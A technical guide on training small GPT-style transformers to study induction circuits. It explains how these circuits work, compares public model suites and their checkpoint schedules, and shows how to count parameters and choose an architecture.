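# Training small GPT-style models for interpretability research: choosing size, data and training budget

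## What an induction circuit is and how a small language model learns one

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside such a network to work out how it computes those probabilities. Many train their own small models so that they know exactly what text the model was trained on and can save it at any stage of training. These models usually follow the left-to-right transformer design that OpenAI's GPT series made standard. Transformers with two or more layers usually develop an induction circuit when trained on ordinary text. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and an induction circuit is a pair of components that continues a pattern that has already occurred once in the text. It is one of the few circuits that researchers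 can follow from start to finish.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, units that are usually a word or a piece of one. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose design many small models copy, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in the text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights (the network's learned numbers) to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In an example from *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025), the text "The fat cat sat on the" provides six predictions to train on. The correct next token is "fat" after "The", "cat" after "The fat", and so on up to "mat" after the full text.

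Cross-entropy loss measures the model's error as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Thomas works through an example with a toy vocabulary of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5755, 0.0387 and 0.3858. The second token is correct, so the loss is −ln 0.0387, or about 3.25. The formula doesn't use the other two probabilities, but all three must sum to one, so raising the second lowers the total of the others. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 nats if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, and 6.9 for 1/1,000.

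Before training, the model gives each token in a vocabulary of V tokens a probability close to 1/V, so the loss starts near ln V. For GPT-2's vocabulary, that is ln 50,257 ≈ 10.82 nats. If the first loss of a run with this vocabulary is far from 10.8, the training script probably has a bug.

A step is one update of the weights. At each step, the training script draws a batch of sequences and averages the loss over every position in them. The batch size is the number of sequences, and the context size is the fixed number of tokens in each. The model's predictions in one sequence don't use tokens from another, so a repetition can help the model only if both occurrences are in the same sequence. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

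### Inside the transformer

The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which gives a vector of perhaps 512 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at that position, which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, another table turns the vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token, and the logits become probabilities. If the input and output tables are the same, the embeddings are "tied", which is the default for GPT-2 in Hugging Face's model library.

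Much of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the stream after any layer equals the initial embedding plus the sum of everything the components have written so far. This additivity matters for interpretability because it lets a researcher single out what one component contributed.

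Those components are MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) and attention heads. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and each layer runs several of them in parallel. In a model of width 512 with 8 heads per layer, each head usually works with vectors of 64 numbers.

An attention head has two parts. The query-key part determines where to look. It multiplies the current position's vector x by one matrix to get a query, Qx, and the vector y at each available position by another to get a key, Ky. The larger the dot product Qx · Ky, the more weight that position receives, and the weights sum to one. The output-value part determines what to copy. It multiplies each y by a third matrix, M, and adds the result, My, scaled by that position's weight, to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress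 that the two parts are separable. Once the weights are fixed, each position's contribution depends only on M and y.

### The circuit on "a b c a b"

Suppose the model has read a b c a b and has to predict the sixth token. If the text is repeating, that token is c. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict it.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query from position 5 (b) |
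|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | no earlier token to copy | no |
| 2 | b | "preceded by a" | no |
| 3 | c | "preceded by b" | yes |
| 4 | a | "preceded by c" | no |
| 5 | b | "preceded by a" | no |

The first layer contains a previous-token head. Its query-key part puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one, and its output-value part writes that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. After this layer, the stream at position 3 encodes both the current token, c, and the previous token, b.

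The second layer contains the induction head. At position 5 the current token is b, and the head computes its query from that. Its keys come from the "preceded by" information rather than from the tokens themselves. The query for b therefore matches position 3, so the head attends there, and its output-value part copies the token at that position, raising the logit of c. The same thing happened one position earlier, where the second a matched "preceded by a" at position 2 and the head correctly promoted b.

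This works because each key describes the token one place to its left. With ordinary keys, the query for b would match the earlier b, and the head would copy it and predict another b. On the first pass through a b c, the query has nothing to match, and Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads then attend to the first token of the sequence and have almost no effect.

The rule does not depend on which tokens stand in for a, b and c. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a symmetry, meaning that if the vocabulary is relabelled consistently, the same mechanism that completes ab…a with b completes uv…u with v. Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context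 Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then defined an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching, which researchers now turn into a score) and raise that token's logit (copying).

### Why it takes two layers

A little algebra shows what the first layer supplies. Write E(b) for the embedding of b and P for the matrix with which the previous-token head copies. Leaving out position vectors, MLPs and the other heads, the stream at position 3 after the first layer is E(c) + P E(b). The induction head's score for position 3, seen from position 5, is then roughly

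QE(b) · KE(c) + QE(b) · KP E(b)

The first term depends only on b and c, so it is the same whether or not c ever followed b in this text. The second term compares b with the token before c, and training can make it large exactly when the two are equal. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds into another head's key.

A one-layer model has only the first term. Elhage and colleagues found that what it can learn amounts to a table of "skip-trigrams", each of which raises the probability of a token when one particular token appeared earlier and another is current. The model can use this table to copy earlier tokens, but only where the training text made the continuation plausible. A single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "keep" determines what the head promotes and the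 current word determines only how much. A one-layer attention model without position information also fails at induction. It makes the same prediction after a b c a b and c b a a b, because the two sequences contain the same tokens and end in the same one, but the right continuations are c and a respectively. Position vectors would fix this only if the earlier b always appeared in the same position.

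Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve the task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, states the limit in terms of sequence length, saying that a single layer fails if its size grows more slowly than the length does. Both results describe how the required size grows, so they rule out less at a context size of 512 than they seem to. An experiment by Olsson and colleagues is more relevant to small models. They changed the architecture so that each key already included information from the previous token, which they called a "smeared key". This shifted key was what one-layer models had lacked, and with it they acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, as Barez and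 colleagues recount.

Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm that does not need a previous-token head. Models such as GPT-2 can use it because they put position vectors into the residual stream. An early head can fetch the position of the earlier b, and a later head can attend to the next position. This also takes two layers, but the information enters through the later head's query.

### Where the idea came from, and how the parts form

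Elhage and colleagues found induction heads while analyzing one- and two-layer attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens. In the two-layer model, several induction heads in the second layer used the output of a single first-layer head. That head attended mostly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two positions back. Most of the remaining heads did not compose with others and behaved like additional skip-trigrams.

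Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads appear abruptly, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in every model with more than one layer. In the same window, the loss curve showed a bump and the models became much better at using context, which the researchers measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a sequence with the loss on the 50th. The evidence for their larger thesis, that induction heads account for most learning from context, was much stronger in small models than in large ones. The token window is specific to those runs. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that batch size and context size predict when the heads form.

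The circuit forms abruptly partly because each piece is of little use without the others. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind the symmetry argument, works out the order in which the pieces form. In its task, the model sees N pairs of an item and a label, then sees one item again and must give its label.

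The second head learns to copy first. While attention is still spread evenly, it retrieves an average of everything in the context. That average includes the right label, so passing it on lowers the loss slightly. The gradient toward copying is proportional to 1/N. The second head then learns to match. An untrained first layer also averages over what came before, and the label's position contains a stronger trace of the label's item than any other position does. That trace is enough to train the query-key part of the second head, but the gradient is now only of order 1/N². Attention to the previous token sharpens last. It sharpens quickly because the rest of the circuit is already in place, so every improvement immediately lowers the loss.

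The proof covers a simplified two-layer model whose weights all start at zero, with three trainable parameters representing the three parts. In simulations, these three parameters still dominated when 16 others were also trained. The proof does not show whether the order holds in a model with MLPs trained on web text.

### What a small model makes possible

Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard two-layer attention-only model, with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 32, and could display its whole computation as a few matrices. The previous-token head appears as a line of large entries just off the diagonal, because each position attends to the one before it.

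This gets much harder with real text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096. After fitting a more readable substitute for the MLP, the researchers multiplied out the model's paths into about 331 million direct connections. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers could establish that this was noise, a by-product of squeezing many connections through a narrow residual stream, because they had the training data to search. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the helpful connections still outnumbered the original parameters, so the model was far from fully understood even with access to every weight. A GPT-2 vocabulary makes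 the problem harder because a single head's copying table, written out token by token, has about 2.5 billion entries.

Small models are also cheap enough to train more than once. Musat and colleagues showed in simplified transformers that when several induction circuits can solve a task, the initial weights determine which one forms, so a finding from one seed may not hold for others. Most research groups can afford ten runs of a two-layer model. Researchers can also reduce the repetition in the training text, change nothing else, and see whether the circuit still forms.

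The running example is a two-layer GPT-style model with width 512, 8 heads per layer, MLPs, tied embeddings and the GPT-2 vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It trains on English web text in batches of 32 sequences with a context size of 512, or 16,384 tokens per step.

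## Deciding whether to train a model or download one

A researcher who wants to study an induction circuit may not need to train a model. Many small language models are free to download, and some come with checkpoints from throughout training. Training a new model takes computer time and can produce misleading results, because a bug in a new script that stops a circuit from forming is easy to mistake for a finding about the circuit. Training is worth the effort when no public model has what the researcher needs.

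It makes sense to write down the research question, then list what is needed to answer it, before looking at models. For example, a trained model is enough to work out how a two-layer transformer continues a repeated name, but finding out why it learned to do so usually takes several training runs that differ in only one respect.

### What to put on the list

Any claim about why a model learned something requires the training text itself, not just a label such as "web text". The Anthropic researchers needed the text to dismiss the link from "IN" to "utions" as noise. A record of the order in which the model saw the text is even more useful. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the tokenized and shuffled dataset for each of its seeds, so anyone can look up what a model had seen by a given step.

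Early checkpoints matter for questions about learning, such as when an attention head forms or which of two heads forms first. The final checkpoint is enough for all other questions.

A claim about two-layer models in general, rather than one particular model, requires training several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were less so. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), two seeds of the same model ended up at about 0.5. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy, and the loss spiked during both. Test answers are only indirect evidence about circuits, but they are a reason not to assume that two models with similar scores work alike inside.

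The last item is a changed architecture. Some comparisons between architectures already exist, such as those between models with and without MLPs. But a researcher who wanted to repeat the "smeared key" experiment of Olsson and colleagues at a new size would have to train new models.

If a public model has everything on the list, it makes sense to download it. If it lacks one item, the researcher can either train a model or narrow the question. Narrowing the question often takes less work, since a claim about one named model requires only one download.

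### The ready-made models

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the public models most similar to the running example, twelve toy models that he trained for interpretability work. They are available through TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and altering a model's internal values. The models have one to four layers and a width of 512. Each depth has an attention-only version, one with MLPs that use the standard GELU activation function, and one with MLPs that use SoLU, which Anthropic designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. The two-layer models are called attn-only-2l, gelu-2l and solu-2l. Nanda trained each model on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code, and saved about 200 checkpoints, with more of them early in the run. Every input has to begin with the special start-of-sequence token used in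 training, or the models will probably not work properly.

At each depth, Nanda used the same initial weights and data order for all three versions. That makes the versions easier to compare, but they are not independent, so finding the same circuit in all three is closer to one observation than to three. For example, head 6 of the second layer (counting from zero) is an induction head in all three two-layer models. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes head 6 from its neighbors, so the shared starting weights probably explain the agreement.

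The best source of models trained from several random seeds is Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. Its models come in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a curated collection of English documents totaling about 300 billion tokens. The original suite has one run per size. PolyPythias adds nine more runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), and every run has 154 checkpoints. Stanford researchers also trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium from five seeds each, with 600 checkpoints per run.

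*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) presents five small models, with between 1.25 and 35 million parameters, trained on short generated stories. The models, the stories, the code that generated them and the training code are all public, and each model takes at most 12 hours to train on a single A100 graphics processor. This makes the suite a good starting point for someone who expects to train a model eventually, because they can first reproduce a known model and then change one thing.

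The interpretability company Goodfire released a four-layer model with 67 million parameters in May 2026. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) trained it on a subset of the Pile and then split its weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces, of which only about 10,000 were in use. They also released a code library for reproducing the work. The reason to choose this model is its existing decomposition, which gives researchers a way to divide it up other than by attention head. The two divisions can differ. For example, Braun and colleagues found that attention to the previous token, which the textbook induction circuit assigns to a single head, was spread over several heads in their model.

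Timaeus, a research organization that studies how structure forms during training, offers a different model of the same size, Dodecahedron-67M, with 53 checkpoints from a run on 40 billion tokens of FineWeb, a web-text dataset. An older Timaeus collection, *Models: dm*, contains attention-only transformers that differ only in width, from 8 to 2,048. The page for one of them, *dm16 Checkpoints*, lists every intermediate checkpoint up to number 75,000 but does not name the training text, so the model is suitable for studying the effects of width but not of data.

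| Models | Size | Training text | Runs per size | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's toy models | 1–4 layers, width 512 | 22B tokens, web text and Python | 1 of each version | about 200 |
| Pythia with PolyPythias | 14M–410M parameters | 300B tokens of the Pile | 10 | 154 |
| Larger Pythia models | up to 12B parameters | 300B tokens of the Pile | 1 | 154 |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124M and 355M parameters | web text | 5 | 600 |
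| SimpleStories suite | 1.25M–35M parameters | 2M generated stories | 1 | finished model and training code |
| Goodfire's model | 67M parameters | subset of the Pile | 1 | finished model |
| Dodecahedron-67M | 67M parameters | 40B tokens of FineWeb | 1 | 53 |

### Whether the files still load

A finished model needs only hosting, but the software around it needs upkeep. Nanda uploaded the checkpoints of his one-layer attention-only model, *Attn_Only_1L512W_C4_Code*, in October 2022. People still use the toy models a great deal, and the page for the one-layer SoLU version, Nanda's *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*, shows about 23,000 downloads in a month. That page doesn't describe the model, so users have to get the details from Nanda's glossary.

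In April, Larson (2026) announced a major new version of TransformerLens in *TransformerLens 3.0*, two months after taking over as primary maintainer. The new version replaces HookedTransformer, the class that loads Nanda's models, with TransformerBridge. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, old code will keep working throughout version 3, and the next major version will drop HookedTransformer. However, TransformerBridge has an adapter for some of Nanda's SoLU models, which the library documents under *neel_solu_old module*.

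Switching from HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge in the middle of a project could cause two problems. First, HookedTransformer adjusted a model's weights on loading, for instance by folding the normalization layers into neighboring matrices, whereas TransformerBridge leaves them unchanged. A head's measured contribution to a logit can therefore change between versions unless the researcher turns on compatibility mode. Second, HookedTransformer uses a setting called `checkpoint_index` to select a checkpoint, but the TransformerLens migration guide does not list it among the settings that carry over, move or disappear. For a study of the toy models' training, it is safest to keep the library fixed at a version that works.

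### Where the checkpoints fall

Where the checkpoints fall in training matters more than how many there are. Multiplying the step number by the batch size and the context size gives the number of tokens, which makes schedules comparable. Aoyama and colleagues report that induction heads emerge between 64 million and 3 billion tokens, depending on the training setup, so a useful schedule needs several checkpoints in that range.

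Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The suite has checkpoints at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step. Six of these are in the range, at steps 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,000. Older documentation may leave out the eleven checkpoints before step 1,000, which make Pythia suitable. Nanda's glossary, for example, lists only 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first of which would come after 2.1 billion tokens.

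Even so, six checkpoints show training only coarsely. Van der Wal and colleagues report that induction heads form in Pythia at around step 1,000, where the neighboring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. A researcher can tell which two checkpoints a head formed between, but can't follow its development or tell which of two heads came first if both appeared in the same gap.

The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for OLMo, its open model family, but by the first checkpoint the model had already trained on 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues concluded that this was probably too late to study how induction heads form, because the heads would already be there and researchers would have no earlier checkpoint for comparison. The same model would still be suitable for studying a finished circuit.

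Other models besides Pythia seem to have early enough checkpoints, although Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available family that did. Nanda's 200 checkpoints would be 110 million tokens apart if evenly spaced, and he put them closer together at the start. Dodecahedron-67M has 53 checkpoints at logarithmic intervals from the first step, and each step is 524,000 tokens. If the intervals are regular, roughly twenty of those checkpoints lie between 64 million and 3 billion tokens.

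Someone who trains a model can choose how to space its checkpoints. In their own runs, Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens: at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that.

### Three example questions

A researcher who wants to know which first-layer head provides input to the induction head in a two-layer model with MLPs is studying a finished circuit, so downloading gelu-2l is the right choice. The training text and early checkpoints hardly matter here. But gelu-2l is a single training run, so if the answer is meant to hold for two-layer models in general, the researcher will need to train a few more from other seeds.

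To test whether attention to the previous token sharpens last, as it does in the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, the researcher has to watch the circuit form. It makes sense to start with the free gelu-2l checkpoints and measure both heads in each. If both heads change between the same two checkpoints, the next step is to train a model and save it more often. The run can stop soon after the heads have formed, so it needs far fewer tokens than the 22 billion Nanda used. With a fixed seed, the researcher can also repeat the part of the run where the heads form and save every few steps, provided the software and hardware reproduce the first run exactly.

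The third question is whether repetition in the training text causes the circuit to form. No pair of models in the table differs only in repetition. Comparing Pythia with the SimpleStories models would not settle the question, because they also differ in vocabulary, size and batch size, any of which might be responsible. The researcher has to train at least two sets of models on texts that differ in repetition, with everything else equal and the same seeds in both sets. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models for this reason.

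Searching for existing models before training is still worthwhile, because someone may have already run a suitable controlled comparison. *Tokenizer ablations*, for example, is a collection of 220 models trained from scratch to compare tokenizers, so a question about the effect of the vocabulary might need no new training. Eighteen of the models have 8 layers and a width of 512, and each was trained on 3.5 billion tokens.

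The running example belongs with the third question. The researcher needs to alter English web text and see whether the circuit still forms, but a fifth of gelu-2l's training text is Python code, which can't be removed after training. So the researcher has to train a model. The checkpoint schedule of Aoyama and colleagues suits this well. At 16,384 tokens per step, the first checkpoint comes at about step 15 and the 100-million-token one at about step 6,100. Each checkpoint takes roughly 130 megabytes, so all thirty fit in 4 gigabytes, or about 12 if the researcher also saves the optimizer's state to resume from any of them.

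Gelu-2l is still useful for testing measurement code. If a script meant to detect induction heads doesn't flag head 6 in the second layer, the script needs fixing before anyone runs it on a new model.

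## Choosing depth, width and architecture

Researchers have to choose a model's shape before training, because changing it means restarting the run. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the residual stream vector. Together with the vocabulary size, they account for nearly all of the parameter count. Depth and width also limit which circuits can form and determine how hard those circuits are to read.

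### Counting parameters

In a GPT-2-style layer of width d, the attention heads share four d × d matrices, one each for queries, keys, values and output. The MLP expands the vector from d numbers to 4d and then shrinks it back, using two matrices of 4d² weights each. That comes to 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights per layer. The table that turns tokens into vectors has one row of d numbers per vocabulary token, and an untied model has a second table of the same size for its output. So

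parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width² + vocabulary × width (counted twice if untied)

The formula leaves out biases, normalization weights and learned position vectors, which add few weights. In the running example, position vectors for 512 positions add 0.26 million. The formula also leaves out the number of heads, because eight heads of dimension 64 use matrices of the same size as four heads of dimension 128.

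| Model | Layers | Width | Vocabulary | Weights in the layers | Weights in the token tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's one-layer model | 1 | 256 | 4,096 | 0.79M | 2.1M (untied) | 2.9M |
| Running example | 2 | 512 | 50,257 | 6.3M | 25.7M (tied) | 32.0M |
| Goodfire's model | 4 | 768 | 50,277 | 28.3M | 38.6M (tied) | 66.9M |

The results agree with the published totals for the two released models. For the Goodfire model, Braun and colleagues report about 28 million non-embedding parameters (all the weights outside the token tables) and 67 million in total.

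Published model names don't all count parameters the same way. TinyStories-33M, one of the models Eldan and Li trained on short machine-written children's stories, has four layers and a width of 768, the same as Goodfire's model, but its name suggests half the size. Finke and colleagues explain that the name leaves out the embeddings and that the model has 68 million parameters in total. (The formula gives 28 million for the layers, not 33 million, and they don't explain the gap.) They add that the two ways of counting have already caused misunderstandings, and recommend counting every parameter when looking for the smallest model that can write grammatical English.

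The formula also fails for layers that aren't built like GPT-2's. It gives 40 million parameters for the largest SimpleStories model, which has 12 layers and a width of 512, but Finke and colleagues list 35 million. Having the training script print the exact count is safest.

In the running example, the token table holds 80% of the weights. A third layer would add only 3.1 million weights. Doubling the width would bring the total to about 77 million, with two thirds still in the table. A smaller vocabulary would shrink the model far more than removing a layer, though the choice of vocabulary size depends on the training text.

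Tying the input and output tables saves 25.7 million weights but restricts what the model can do without its layers. Ignoring normalization, the direct path from input to output scores token b after token a as E(a) · E(b), which is also the score for a after b. English word order isn't symmetric ("of the" is far more common than "the of"), so the attention heads and MLPs have to learn the asymmetry. With untied tables, the direct path can learn by itself which token usually follows which.

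### Why one layer is not enough

The algebra in the first section showed that a single attention layer can't compare the current token with the token before the one it attends to. The proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* is more general, because it allows any position encoding and any processing before and after the attention. It uses a game from communication theory in which Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Since Alice doesn't know i, her message has to distinguish every possible string, which takes at least k bits.

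An induction task can encode this game. Alice's bits go in every second position of a sequence. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. Induction on the last token means finding the earlier "?" and copying the token after it, which is 0, the bit Bob wanted.

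Now suppose a one-layer transformer can do this. At the last position, each head computes a weighted average over the whole sequence. Alice can compute her positions' contribution without knowing Bob's markers, because with one layer the keys and values there depend only on her bits. For each head, she sends Bob the average over her positions and its total weight, and he adds his share and finishes the computation. The length of her message is proportional to heads × width × bits of precision. It must be at least k bits, so this product has to grow in proportion to the sequence length. The argument fails with a second layer because, after a previous-token head has run, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains Bob's marker, and she can no longer compute her share alone.

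The size a two-layer transformer needs to solve the task grows only as the logarithm of the length, which is why the paper describes the one-layer requirement as exponentially larger. The one-layer requirement is still modest at short lengths. A context of 512 tokens has room for about 255 of Alice's bits, while eight heads that each pass on 64 numbers at 16 bits of precision can carry 8,192 bits. The theorem therefore does not rule out a one-layer version of the running example. Such a model could in principle carry a compressed copy of the whole context to the last position and look up the answer there, but training doesn't seem to find that solution. Bietti and colleagues, whose experiments the paper recounts, had difficulty training one-layer transformers on an induction task that two-layer ones could learn, and Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models never formed induction heads on ordinary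 text.

### What two layers can do

The textbook induction circuit matches a single token, which is a weak clue in English, where "the" may have occurred twenty times with twenty different continuations. Matching the last two or three tokens would be much more informative, and there is evidence that small models do some of this. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described two-layer attention-only models he had trained. He replaced the attention of individual heads with idealized patterns and measured how much of each head's effect on the loss remained. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's effect. For the induction head, a pattern that matched one token, or attended to the start of the sequence, preserved about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens preserved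 another 10%.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a model with two layers and one head per layer can match the last k tokens for any k, if it also has MLPs, normalization and relative position encodings. Earlier constructions needed either three layers or a number of heads that grew with k.

The paper's warm-up version, which has two heads in the first layer, is the easiest to follow. To match two tokens, one head averages the current token and the one before it with weights of 1/4 and 3/4. This gives ¾a + ¼b after "a b" and ¾b + ¼a after "b a", so the average preserves the order. The other head computes the same kind of average over the two tokens before the current one. The MLP and normalization then scale both vectors to length one. In the second layer, a head compares the first head's vector at the current position with the second head's vector at every earlier position. Their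 dot product is 1 when the two pairs of tokens are identical and less than 1 otherwise, so with large enough attention scores the second-layer head attends only to tokens that followed the same pair. For k = 1, the construction reduces to the ordinary induction circuit.

The proof gives every vocabulary token its own directions in the residual stream, which takes a width of 6V + 3. For GPT-2's vocabulary that is 301,545, almost 600 times the width of the running example. A real model has to represent its tokens in far fewer dimensions, so it will match them less exactly. The paper also shows that gradient descent finds an induction head in a simplified two-layer model, but only for matches on one token.

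MLPs matter for matching long patterns, even though they never move information between positions. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under a technical assumption, that a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer can't match patterns of four or more tokens. A model with eight heads has more capacity, but this result is still a reason to keep the MLPs when studying long matches.

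### Smeared keys

The smeared keys that let one-layer models learn induction take very little machinery. Olsson and colleagues gave each head one extra trainable number, α, and replaced the key at position j with

σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here σ maps α into the range from 0 to 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head uses its ordinary keys, and when it is 0, each position uses its left neighbor's key. In the sequence a b c a b, the position of c then has the key for b, so the head can find it without relying on an earlier layer. Training adjusts α along with the other weights, so each head can learn its own mixture of the two keys.

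Smeared keys gave the one-layer model its new ability with only 12 extra parameters, one for each attention head. A second layer at the model's width of 768 would have added about 7 million. The comparison is convincing because little else changed. Smeared keys also helped the two-layer model, whose use of context improved earlier in training than usual.

Smeared keys are useful for testing an explanation but are a poor default for the running example, because a model with them may never develop a previous-token head. The researcher then couldn't study how that head and the induction head form together. Olsson and colleagues also caution against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where induction may explain only part of in-context learning.

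### What more layers, heads and MLPs add

Beyond two layers, extra depth lowers the loss but does little for in-context learning, the ability that induction heads support. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was under 0.15 nats before induction heads formed. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats in every model with two or more layers, up to 40. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage over small ones appeared within the first ten tokens. A researcher interested only in induction therefore gains little from a third layer.

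More layers make the circuit harder to find. Two layers of eight heads have 64 pairs in which an earlier head can feed a later one, four layers have 384, and six have 960. In each pair, the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values. The location of the induction heads also becomes less predictable. They formed in the last layer of the attention-only models, mostly in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, and mostly in the first half of the 24- and 40-layer models.

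Testing the heads also takes more compute in larger models. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head, one at a time, scales as N^1.33 for a model with N parameters, because larger models have more heads and each test takes longer. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 21 times as much compute to test. They ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models and none on the full-scale ones.

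Using more heads at the same width adds no parameters. It gives the layer more attention patterns, but each head has fewer dimensions for comparing and copying information. The running example has eight heads of 64, and Goodfire's model has six heads of 128. Neither choice guarantees that each head has only one job. Braun and colleagues found attention to the previous token spread over several heads. Their decomposition also shows that a model can use its layers unevenly. Of the roughly 10,000 weight pieces in use, 3,709 were in the first layer, 848 in the second, 1,943 in the third and 3,472 in the fourth.

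MLPs account for two thirds of the weights in each layer, or 4.2 million of the running example's 6.3 million. They can compute things that attention alone can't, such as recognizing that several word pieces together form a name. But they are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues could read an induction head's mechanism from the weights of an attention-only model but not from those of a model with MLPs. In their ablations of small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement from context seemed to come from induction heads, but they considered the same experiment only suggestive for models with MLPs.

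### Simplifying the architecture

The most drastic simplification is to remove the MLPs. In an attention-only model, everything except the attention pattern is linear, so a researcher can multiply the matrices along any path to calculate its effect. This makes it ideal for learning how the circuit works. It is less suitable for finding out whether a change in the text affects the models people use, because their MLPs might perform part of the circuit's function or compete with the circuit during training.

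GPT-2 also rescales each vector before every attention layer and MLP, and once more before the output. This normalization complicates analysis because the scale depends on the whole vector. If one head writes a large vector into the stream, every other component's contribution to the logits shrinks. Without normalization, the contributions add up. Models usually include it because it makes training more stable, and the risk of omitting it increases with depth. Anthropic trained its one-layer model without normalization or biases, and kept training under control by constraining the size of the weights and clipping unusually large gradients. Normalization can also be part of the computation, as it is in the two-token matching construction, so removing it may change which circuits form.

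There are three common replacements for GPT-2's activation function, GELU:

- ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so a neuron is plainly on or off. GELU lets small negative values through. But a ReLU neuron that is off for all of the training text receives no gradient and may stay off for good.
- SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer, which favors a few strongly active neurons. That is how it is meant to help interpretation, but each neuron's output now depends on all the others in its layer.
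- A bilinear MLP has no activation function. It computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them together, number by number. Its weights can be read without running any text through the model, but it needs three matrices instead of two, so at the usual inner width of 4d a layer has 16d² weights rather than 12d².

Bilinear MLPs allowed Finke and colleagues to compute from the weights alone how strongly each token promotes each other token. They trained two one-layer models with 8 million parameters each, one on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start-of-text token to "once", and stray characters from encoding errors in the stories made up roughly 6 to 10% of the outlying links. They had to leave attention out of the calculation, so it shows only what the MLP learned about single tokens and does not cover induction.

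Position encoding deserves as much thought as the activation function because it affects which induction algorithm a model can learn. The second algorithm from the first section, which finds its target by position, needs position vectors in the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues' models did not add any, so they could not use it. Goodfire's model doesn't add them either, because its rotary encoding rotates queries and keys according to their position instead. A researcher who wants only the textbook circuit can choose either of these designs. With GPT-2's position vectors, both algorithms are possible, and finding a head that behaves like an induction head doesn't show which one it uses.

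### How far a very simple model can be read

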